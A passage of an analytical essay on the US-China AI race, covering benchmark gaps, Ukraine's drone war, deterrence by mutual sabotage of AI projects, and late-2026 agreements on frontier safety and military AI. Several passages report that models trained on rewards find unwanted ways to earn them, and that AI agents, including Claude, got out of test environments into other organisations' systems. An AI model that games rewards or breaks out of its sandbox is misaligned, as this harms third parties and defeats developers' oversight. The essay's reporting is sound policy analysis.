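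There is strong evidence that the gap between Chinese and American models on Arena is small because voters can no longer tell good models apart, not because Chinese developers have caught up. Arena's text ranking measures everyday chat, and in November Claude Opus 4.6 was still seventh, one point above Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Yet Opus 4.6 never finished the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which GPT-5.6 Sol completed in most attempts. Someone who asks for a recipe or a cover letter will hardly notice such a difference, but an intelligence agency will. A small gap on Arena is therefore good evidence that Chinese models are adequate for office work, including a staff officer's, but poor evidence of how well they can hack.

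Companies can also game the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large developers could test many private versions on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest score among 27 similar models is probably due partly to luck. The companies that gained most were American, so the practice may have exaggerated the American lead. Arena disputed parts of the analysis.

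Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by combining many tests into one index. It reports that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months. The average lag, shown in the table, is seven months, based on data up to December 2025. Since January 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average (Epoch AI). CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, based on its own tests.

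Part of this spread comes from how people count months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets the same score as an earlier American one. It can be compared with the closest American model above it, the closest below it, or a smooth line through all the American models. scaling01 prefers the smooth line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The gap also depends on whether one counts from a model's first demonstration or its release. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, against 146.8 for OpenAI's o3, a difference well within the margin of error. Alibaba was a little over three months behind o3's release on 16 April, but seven months behind the early version OpenAI showed on 20 December 2024. The December date better reflects what OpenAI could do, while the April date better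 reflects what the Pentagon could buy.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But it was significantly behind them at hacking in the joint test mentioned earlier, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both results can be right, but the hacking result is the one that matters for power.

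China's six leading AI companies also have only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI estimates. This could put them at a disadvantage if each new generation of models costs more to train, though the Chinese government could choose to make up the difference.

### Ukraine's drone war

Ukraine is the strongest evidence since 1940 for the fielding view. Its defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2024, nearly all from Ukrainian makers, and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. An FPV drone is a small, cheap aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. In November 2025 the US Army, which has a far larger budget, was buying about 50,000 drones a year, and Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll wanted at least a million within two or three years. Ukrainian officials said in early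 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties. Outsiders can't verify this figure, but Russian tactics, such as sending men forward in twos and threes or on motorcycles, suggest that it isn't far off.

Ukraine reorganised its forces around drones, the step that Horowitz's theory treats as difficult. In 2024 it made its drone troops a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Units earn points by uploading video of confirmed hits, and can spend them on more drones through an online market. Drones that work therefore attract orders quickly, and manufacturers get feedback from the soldiers who flew them instead of from a requirements office.

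This speed matters because each side soon counters whatever the other introduces, and a programme that takes twelve years to deliver a weapon cannot keep up. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which is guided by satellite navigation, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024.

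Jamming is also the reason for putting AI into drones. An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. As it descends towards a tank, hills and buildings block the signal, and a jammer on the tank may drown it out, so the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the tank on the screen while the link still works. Software on a small computer aboard the drone then finds the tank in each new video frame, even if it moves, and steers the drone towards it until impact without a radio link.

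Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. On average, a force needs about 6.7 drones for each hit at a 15 per cent hit rate and about 1.3 at 75 per cent. If a plain drone cost $500 and a guided one $750, each hit would cost about $3,300 with plain drones and $1,000 with guided ones.

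Those success rates probably describe good conditions. If guidance worked that well everywhere, Ukraine would have put it in every drone by now. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on AI-powered drones, but in July 2026 Späth still described guidance in every drone as a future goal. Fibre-optic cable is an alternative to guidance that uses no AI. In 2024 Russia began flying drones that unwind a thin cable behind them, which jammers cannot block, and Ukraine soon copied the idea.

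Besides guidance, Ukrainian forces use AI to search satellite images for Russian positions. In January 2026 an armed ground robot detected and tracked three Russian soldiers, who surrendered to it. In April Ukrainian forces captured a position with unmanned machines alone, which Späth considers a first in military history. We can't tell from these two episodes how often such attacks fail.

None of this needed a frontier model. The guidance program recognises and follows an object in a picture, and it's small enough to run on a cheap circuit board. A language model would be far too large and slow. Ukraine has no frontier developer and hardly any AI chips by American or Chinese standards. Elbaum calls military predominance "a derivative of AI model supremacy", which may be true of planning software like Maven but poorly describes the weapons that have done most of the damage in Ukraine.

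### What Ukraine gets from abroad

Ukraine's first place in drones depends on other countries. Many of the motors, batteries, cameras and magnets come from China, which also sells to Russia. In October 2024 Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, and Skydio had to ration batteries. Beijing could do far more damage to Ukraine by restricting these parts. China may have no combat experience with drones, but it could probably make more of them than any other country, so it would rank first by number built in a long war.

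Ukraine's computing also comes from abroad, though in small amounts. Ukrainian drones often carry Nvidia's Jetson boards or the British Raspberry Pi, which are cheap and easy to buy. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine from Auterion, a company with American and German offices. Palantir's software combines satellite images, drone video and Russian soldiers' social media posts into one picture of the battlefield. Ukraine's planned national language model builds on Gemma, an open model from Google.

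American intelligence is harder to replace. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing it for about a week to press Kyiv into negotiations. Ukrainian pilots could still fly short-range drones, but the army lost American help with missile warnings and with finding targets far behind the front. Washington lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed in Jeddah to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. A state that needs another country's satellites can be pressured this way however well it uses AI.

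This dependence weakens Ukraine's claim to be a leading AI power, but it gives little support to the frontier view. Ukraine lacks satellites and component factories, and a better model would not supply either. The frontier side's stronger objection is that Russia has no frontier developer either, so the war can show how much an army can do without a frontier model, but not what would happen if one side had one. If Ukraine could have disabled Russian command networks with a model like GPT-6 Astra, it might have gained more in a week than its drones gained in a year.

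Drones have not decided the war either. In February 2026, four years after the full-scale invasion, Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine. Drones probably saved Ukraine from a worse outcome, since they helped a smaller army that was short of shells stop a larger one. Russia learned quickly and built its own drones in huge numbers, so Ukraine's early advantage shrank. Russia had years to adapt, unlike France in 1940, which Germany defeated before it could do so.

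Drone counts also don't measure how well an army uses its drones. An army with 4.5 million drones and a hit rate of 15 per cent gets 675,000 hits, and an army with a hit rate of 75 per cent needs only 900,000 drones to match it. A table of drone counts would still make the first army look stronger. Target counts are no better, because a target list can include wrong targets, as it did with the school in Minab. Späth reports that Israel's AI targeting systems let its army generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, where it had previously generated 50 a year, but the figure doesn't show how many were the right ones.

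### Adding the measures together

A composite index combines several indicators into one score, and the weights its makers choose often determine which country comes first. *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, is an extreme case. It collects figures on each country's AI clusters, workers, companies and government readiness, but ranks the countries by computing power alone, so the United States easily comes first.

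Its input is also doubtful. It puts the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford's estimate for the whole world. The figure is probably so high because it includes data centres that companies have only planned.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries using dozens of indicators in eight groups, such as research, the economy, education and public opinion. Users can change the weights, but on the default settings the United States ranks first and China second. None of the eight groups covers the armed forces, so Ukraine's drones would add nothing to the country's score.

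An example with made-up weights shows how much the overall scores depend on them. It compares the United States and China on three indicators. The first is the share of computing power from the table above. The second is the number of notable AI models, which is 50 for the United States and 30 for China, according to Caixin Global. The third is industrial robots, which China installs at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web (2026). Each country's score on an indicator is its share of the two countries' total, and its overall score is the weighted sum of these shares.

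| Indicator | United States | China | Weight for a frontier supporter | Weight for a believer in economic spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 88 | 12 | 50% | 20% |
| Notable models | 62.5 | 37.5 | 40% | 20% |
| Industrial robots | 10 | 90 | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall: United States** | | | **70** | **36** |
| **Overall: China** | | | **30** | **64** |

Both columns use the same data but put different countries first. China comes first if robots make up more than about 39 per cent of the index and computing power and models split the rest equally. Someone who thinks power comes from factories could defend that weight, but others could object that most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, and so should not be in the index.

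The same method would rank Ukraine first, ahead of the United States, if small military drones replaced robots as the third indicator and counted for slightly more than half of the total. Hardly anyone believes that Ukraine is the stronger power. The result is absurd because the method adds up things that cannot replace each other. An American data centre does not stop a Russian assault near Pokrovsk, and a million FPV drones in Ukraine cannot train a model or reach a ship in the Pacific.

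## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, and whether slow armed forces make the race safer

An American data centre cannot stop an assault near Pokrovsk, but a rival could attack it. If Beijing believed that a model being trained in Tennessee would let Washington dominate China, it would have a reason to wreck the data centre before the training finished. Washington could have the same reason to attack Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Historians use the term "preventive war" for a war that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. Some people who expect superintelligence think that the fear of attacks on data centres could keep the peace.

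### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call deterrence through the threat of sabotage mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They start from the frontier view that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. No promise to use it peacefully would reassure other states, they argue, so those states would sabotage the project before it got that far. A government that expects this has much less to gain from a bid for dominance.

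The three authors think that states would behave this way anyway, and that governments should agree on rules to make it less dangerous. They deny that their paper calls for attacking anyone.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, a nuclear power threatens to destroy its enemy after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after the reply was published, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

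*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. This is the most likely way for a small lead to become a monopoly. It is also a likely way to lose control of the resulting AI, since people would hardly be checking the work. Even the racing state's allies would have reason to object.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for such a threat to work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the paper, but the views are his own. There must be a line that a state has to cross before it can do the dangerous thing, and its rivals must be able to explain that line and notice when a state crosses it. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target's leaders must care about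 that harm. Abecassis thinks MAIM in its present form fails several of these conditions.

### Would anyone notice an intelligence recursion?

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are choosing advertisements or running ten thousand automated researchers. To learn that, a state needs spies, hacked computers or the developer's own account. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think this is a great obstacle, because security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can find out what they are doing.

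The line that would trigger sabotage is harder to define. If the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads keeps climbing, the company may never do something plainly new in any one month. Abecassis calls this salami slicing, by analogy with a state that takes territory in pieces too small to fight over. A developer could also have one employee approve each new model, so that the work never formally counts as fully autonomous.

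There may also be no separate dangerous project to watch, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is also better at AI research. Developers often improve a finished model by giving it better tools and instructions, so an inspector who tested it in March might underestimate what it can do in June.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian pilot would have to do to be shot down, and that uncertainty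 probably restrains him.

This is a good reply to the demand for a precise threshold, but the facts are clearer in these examples than in AI research. When the power goes out or a jet crosses a border, both sides know roughly what happened and argue only about how serious it is. With an automated laboratory, they might also disagree about what happened.

They also need time to react. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that AI could finish recursively improving itself in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. The pace of research at Anthropic has not shown a sustained doubling so far. That fits the longer estimate, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if Claude did all the research.

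Inspections would greatly help a state judge when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can already tell when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with espionage and later adding formal measures, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. That could work if the early espionage is good enough.

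MAIM also requires governments to leave their developers open to foreign spies. Delaney openly argues that anyone who wants MAIM to succeed should advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. Aschenbrenner wants a locked-down project. Both have a point, because the weak security that lets Beijing check on an American model also lets Beijing steal it. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about terrorists and criminals obtaining dangerous models, so a developer's security would have to stop a criminal gang but let in a foreign intelligence service. That might be possible because the two differ enough in skill, but it would be an unusual goal for a security team.

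### What if sabotage only causes delay?

Frontier developers are currently vulnerable. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the buildings and the chip supply would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research.

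Abecassis doubts that sabotage is enough to stop a rival's AI project. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of it, so they can return to the last good copy after sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips belong to many organisations that use different equipment, so an attacker would struggle to do better. In the role-playing exercises he knows of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace, though he notes that the sample is small.

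A delay can still matter when leads are short. If the United States is six months ahead and Chinese sabotage delays it by eight months, China is two months ahead. But American hackers would do the same to Chinese developers, and if both sides are delayed by eight months, the United States keeps its six-month lead.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a different difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and gets hit, so it is unclear why it would give in.

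The answer depends on three quantities. Let *G* be what the racing state gains if it succeeds, *a* the chance that sabotage ends the project, and *K* any harm that the attack does beyond ending it. Racing is then worth, on average,

(1 − *a*)*G* − *aK*,

and stopping is worth nothing. Suppose that *G* is 100 and *a* is 80 per cent. Racing is worth 20 if the attacker does no further harm. To make stopping the better choice, the attacker has to threaten additional harm of more than 25, a quarter of the whole prize. It could hardly do that without attacking things other than the AI project. Deterrence theorists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, in which the threat is only that the attempt will fail. Abecassis fears that MAIM would drift from denial to punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

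Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that the target has more choices than racing or stopping. They would tie the threat to the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave slower and more visible development alone. If the slower path is worth 30 to the racing state and racing is worth 20, the state will prefer the slower path, and nobody has to threaten further harm. But the slower path is worth 30 only if the rival takes it too, so the argument again depends on inspections.

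They add that the threat is useful even against a government that ignores it, because that government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. This would slow its research and show everybody else what it intended.

### Keeping an attack from becoming a war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder. A worried state would begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The other side would have a chance to back down at each step. They also want both governments to discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response.

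In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt, among other things, that the victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, since a broken project is broken whoever broke it. But they also say that early, limited attacks would tell a rival that it had crossed a line. These two replies are hard to reconcile. When a training run fails and nobody claims responsibility, the engineers will look for a bug. An attacker who wants to send a message has to claim responsibility, and then the victim's government has to explain to its public why it isn't hitting back.

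The targets make restraint harder. An attack on a data centre could also shut down firms that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Delaney warns that the victim may see such an attack as an assault on its whole economy, and suggests building the data centres in remote places. Some data centres are also outside the rival's territory. An American attack on one that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would hit a neutral state and a building full of American chips.

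Delaney quantifies the whole argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China reacts.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

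He concludes that there is about a 25 per cent chance of MAIM working as described. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he would not claim much precision for them. The table also gives a 17 per cent chance of a worse outcome, in which China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. That is two fifths of all the cases in which China attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. With or without MAIM, states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because that is the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. A weaker power such as Russia, which cannot hope to catch up, might prefer war to waiting if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that having escalation ladders and talks is better than having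 neither. Their claim that talking openly about sabotage makes it no more likely is weaker, because a government that has published an escalation ladder will feel some pressure to follow it.

### Dangers from fielded systems and from development

Slow armed forces may give the world more time to deal with some dangers than the AI companies' schedules suggest, but not others, because not all of the dangers arise in the armed forces. People who worry about these scenarios sometimes take comfort in this slowness, reasoning that the world may have more time if the Pentagon needs twelve years to deliver a major weapon.

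| Danger | Where it arises | Direct effect of slow fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and wrong targets | Units that use AI | Fewer units exposed, and later |
| Escalation too fast for people to stop | Automated forces facing each other | Fewer automated forces |
| Loss of control over a model | The developer's data centre | None |
| Theft of a model | The developer's networks and staff | None |
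| Preventive attack on an AI project | Governments that fear the developer's next model | None |

Slow armed forces help most against fast escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Drone swarms and missile defences could react to one another in the same way, but the damage could not be undone. Rendall and colleagues fear that shorter warning times would tempt governments to hand over even nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure a nuclear response if an attack had killed the leadership, is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues also point out that hackers may have compromised one side's systems without its knowledge, so it could enter a crisis far weaker than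 it thinks.

An army that fields fewer automated systems runs less of this risk. If a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, ten years of use carry a risk of about 10 per cent. Fielding it three years late makes a small difference, reducing that to about 7 per cent, but the yearly risk is still 1 per cent once the system is in use.

Delay makes a system safer only if someone uses the time to work on safety. Project Maven, for example, had been in use for years before Palantir added the check that might have prevented the Minab school strike. A slow force may also rush to adopt AI when war starts, and officers could be given a model in a crisis without having trained with it or learned how it fails.

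The dangers of AI begin in development, before armed forces use a model. As Rendall and colleagues explain, developers train models partly by rewarding them for good results, and capable systems often find unwanted ways to earn the reward. The unauthorised actions by AI agents that caused alarm in 2026 took place during developers' own tests and training, with no military user involved. Such incidents can therefore happen however slowly armed forces adopt AI. But they don't show that military use is safer, because developers run enormous numbers of agents and have published accounts of what went wrong, whereas armed forces run fewer and keep their failures secret. The incidents also don't show that a model would escape control permanently, because people noticed and stopped them.

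Slow adoption can make one of the dangers of AI development worse, because defenders also need to adopt new tools. A company or ministry that is slow to install new protective software gives thieves more time to steal a model or prepare an attack. Armed forces that guard networks, watch for missiles and verify agreements would do these jobs better with good AI that they understood. Someone who wants a safer race should therefore hope that drone swarms are adopted slowly but software updates are installed quickly.

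### A smaller prize

Slow conversion also affects the dangers of development indirectly, by making a lead at the frontier less valuable. If superintelligence took as long to become usable power as the atomic bomb did after 1945, a government four months behind would have less to fear. Delaney lists this among the reasons China might never attack. If China expects to follow quickly, or to steal the model, it has no need to risk a war.

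Tan proposes that the winner promise the loser a share of the gains, to weaken the reason to race. Slow armies have a similar effect without any promise, because they give the loser time to catch up before the winner can use its advantage.

Slow armed forces also change what a frightened government has to watch. Suppose a model could give its owner dominance on the day its training ended. A rival would have to attack before that day, based on whatever its spies could learn about a computer program. If dominance required thousands of new interceptors and drones, the rival could wait until satellites showed factories going up. Governments also have long experience of arguing about factories. The rival would have a longer period in which an attack might work, and some generals would find that tempting, but they would at least be deciding on better evidence.

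Hacking needs little conversion, so a rival that mostly fears for its networks gets little comfort from the Pentagon's paperwork.

Slow armed forces can also push a government to race harder. If a state's armed forces take a year longer than its rival's to adopt AI, it needs a lead of more than a year in developing AI to field it first. A state that cannot reform its armed forces will want a longer lead, which it can get by spending more on frontier models, tightening chip controls or sabotaging its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of tanks to warn that a country that pioneers a breakthrough can fall behind if it fails to integrate it. A government might take this as a reason to reform its army, or it might conclude that only an overwhelming lead is safe.

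### Leaders who believe the lead is decisive

All of these calming effects require leaders to know that conversion is slow and to believe that it matters. Tan's formula shows how little belief a race requires. The gain from going first was (1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*) − *I*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *V* − *S* is the difference between coming first and second, and *I* is the cost of deploying. Suppose that a president thinks there is a chance *q* that the lead is decisive. If it is, the difference between first and second is 100, and if armies are as slow as they have been, it is only 5. With *p* at 20 per cent and *I* at 5, the expected gain from going first is

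76*q* − 1.

That is positive when *q* is above about 1.3 per cent, so the president can be almost sure that a lead is worth little and still race. If deploying costs 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 21 per cent, which makes it easier to talk the president out of racing. Attacking a nuclear power could cost far more than 20, so the president would need a much firmer belief that a lead is valuable.

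*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the belief already affects policy. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a state must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and finds it in officials' speeches and in AI companies' lobbying. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri objects that leads gained this way do not last, because the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor measure, for the same reason as Arena's 2.7 per cent, but a lag of about half a year supports his conclusion well enough. The companies and politicians who favour deregulation also have other reasons, such as profit, so the belief may be partly an excuse.

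A firm belief would be most dangerous in a government that thought it was losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and consider it especially plausible if the leading state cannot commit in advance to leaving its rivals alone. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise Washington could make before it had superintelligence that would bind it afterwards. One idea is to train the leading model to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he expects the United States to be reluctant to restrict itself that much, and Beijing would need a way to check that the model had been trained this way.

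For now, disbelief in superintelligence probably protects AI projects from sabotage better than deterrence does. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely but also makes policymakers careless about losing control of AI. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, but he expects Beijing to take the possibility more seriously as AI improves. When a US Treasury Secretary says publicly that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, he makes it easier for Chinese analysts to argue for sabotage, however long the Pentagon would take to use an American lead.

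## Two agreements of late 2026: the White House accord with AI developers and the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

A government that fears a race in AI can try to restrain the companies that build the models or the armed forces that use them. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration tried both. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safeguards for frontier models. On 19 November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither agreement is legally binding, and the Shenzhen understanding has no published text.

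### The accord of 29 September

The accord fills one page. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of any company training and deploying frontier models:

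1. Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

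The clause about hacking responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar ones. This promise is probably the easiest for outsiders to check, because the owner of a hacked system may notice the intrusion.

The outside auditor is the most important new element, since developers have mostly tested their own models. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could test similar models differently and both be satisfied. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow common accounting standards, and a federal board has inspected their work since the Enron scandal. AI auditing has no comparable standards or inspections yet, though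 the signatories have promised to meet regularly and write standards.

On 3 December administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to have met by then. These steps are modest, but because they have dates, anyone can ask in February whether a company has done what it agreed to.

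Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Meanwhile, other laws may give the accord a little force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would run some risk, but one that openly dropped the commitment would probably run very little.

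The accord also leaves out several important companies. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed. The accord doesn't restrict whom the companies sell to, so a developer could pass every audit and still supply an army that lets the model choose its own targets.

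### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The Straits Times reported that Bessent described the understanding in three ways in a single interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be very different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor's approval. The first version would forbid that, along with drones that pick their own targets. The third would allow both if a person had ordered the operation. It would change little, since no government is known to let software start a war. Bessent did not define "major".

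The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His reported statement mentions neither armed forces nor an agreement on military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House on 24 September, so little in the Chinese account was new in November. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

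Beijing may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish the agreement. Or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a specific commitment. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" at his press conference, and Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

President Biden and Xi reached an earlier, firmer understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It covered only that decision and provided for no inspectors, but officials in either country could cite its text.

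Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York in September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had expected a hotline, and said its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared.

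Such a channel could matter a great deal if an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and got into a Chinese military network. Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that this was not an attack. Beijing would have little reason to believe the message unless the two sides had already exchanged reports about smaller accidents.

### Is it separate from the race?

Bessent says the AI race, in which he thinks the United States must stay ahead, is separate from human involvement in military decisions. That is reasonable for the decision to start a war, where waiting an hour for a president does little harm.

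In a fast battle the two matters are harder to separate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. Suppose a missile defence unit needs 60 seconds to respond if an officer approves each shot and 5 seconds if software fires by itself. Either side can respond 55 seconds faster by removing the officer, whatever the other does. If both do so, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to stop a mistake. Both would be better off keeping the rule that an officer must approve each shot, but each has a reason to break it and neither can easily see whether the other has.

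Neither government has stopped building such weapons. The day after the companies signed the accord, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The understanding might still govern how that command operates, but nobody outside the two governments has seen its terms.

### Earlier rules for armed forces

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In one encouraging precedent, the treaty's members banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army had used them in war.

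The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict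 the rest.

The 163 states that backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October could write a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in 1997, and their treaty greatly reduced the use of mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) has produced only voluntary commitments, and support for them has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's statement in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second summit's statement in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the principles, not including the United States or China. The Shenzhen understanding is a small recovery because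 it at least involves the two countries that matter most.

### The EU's rules for developers

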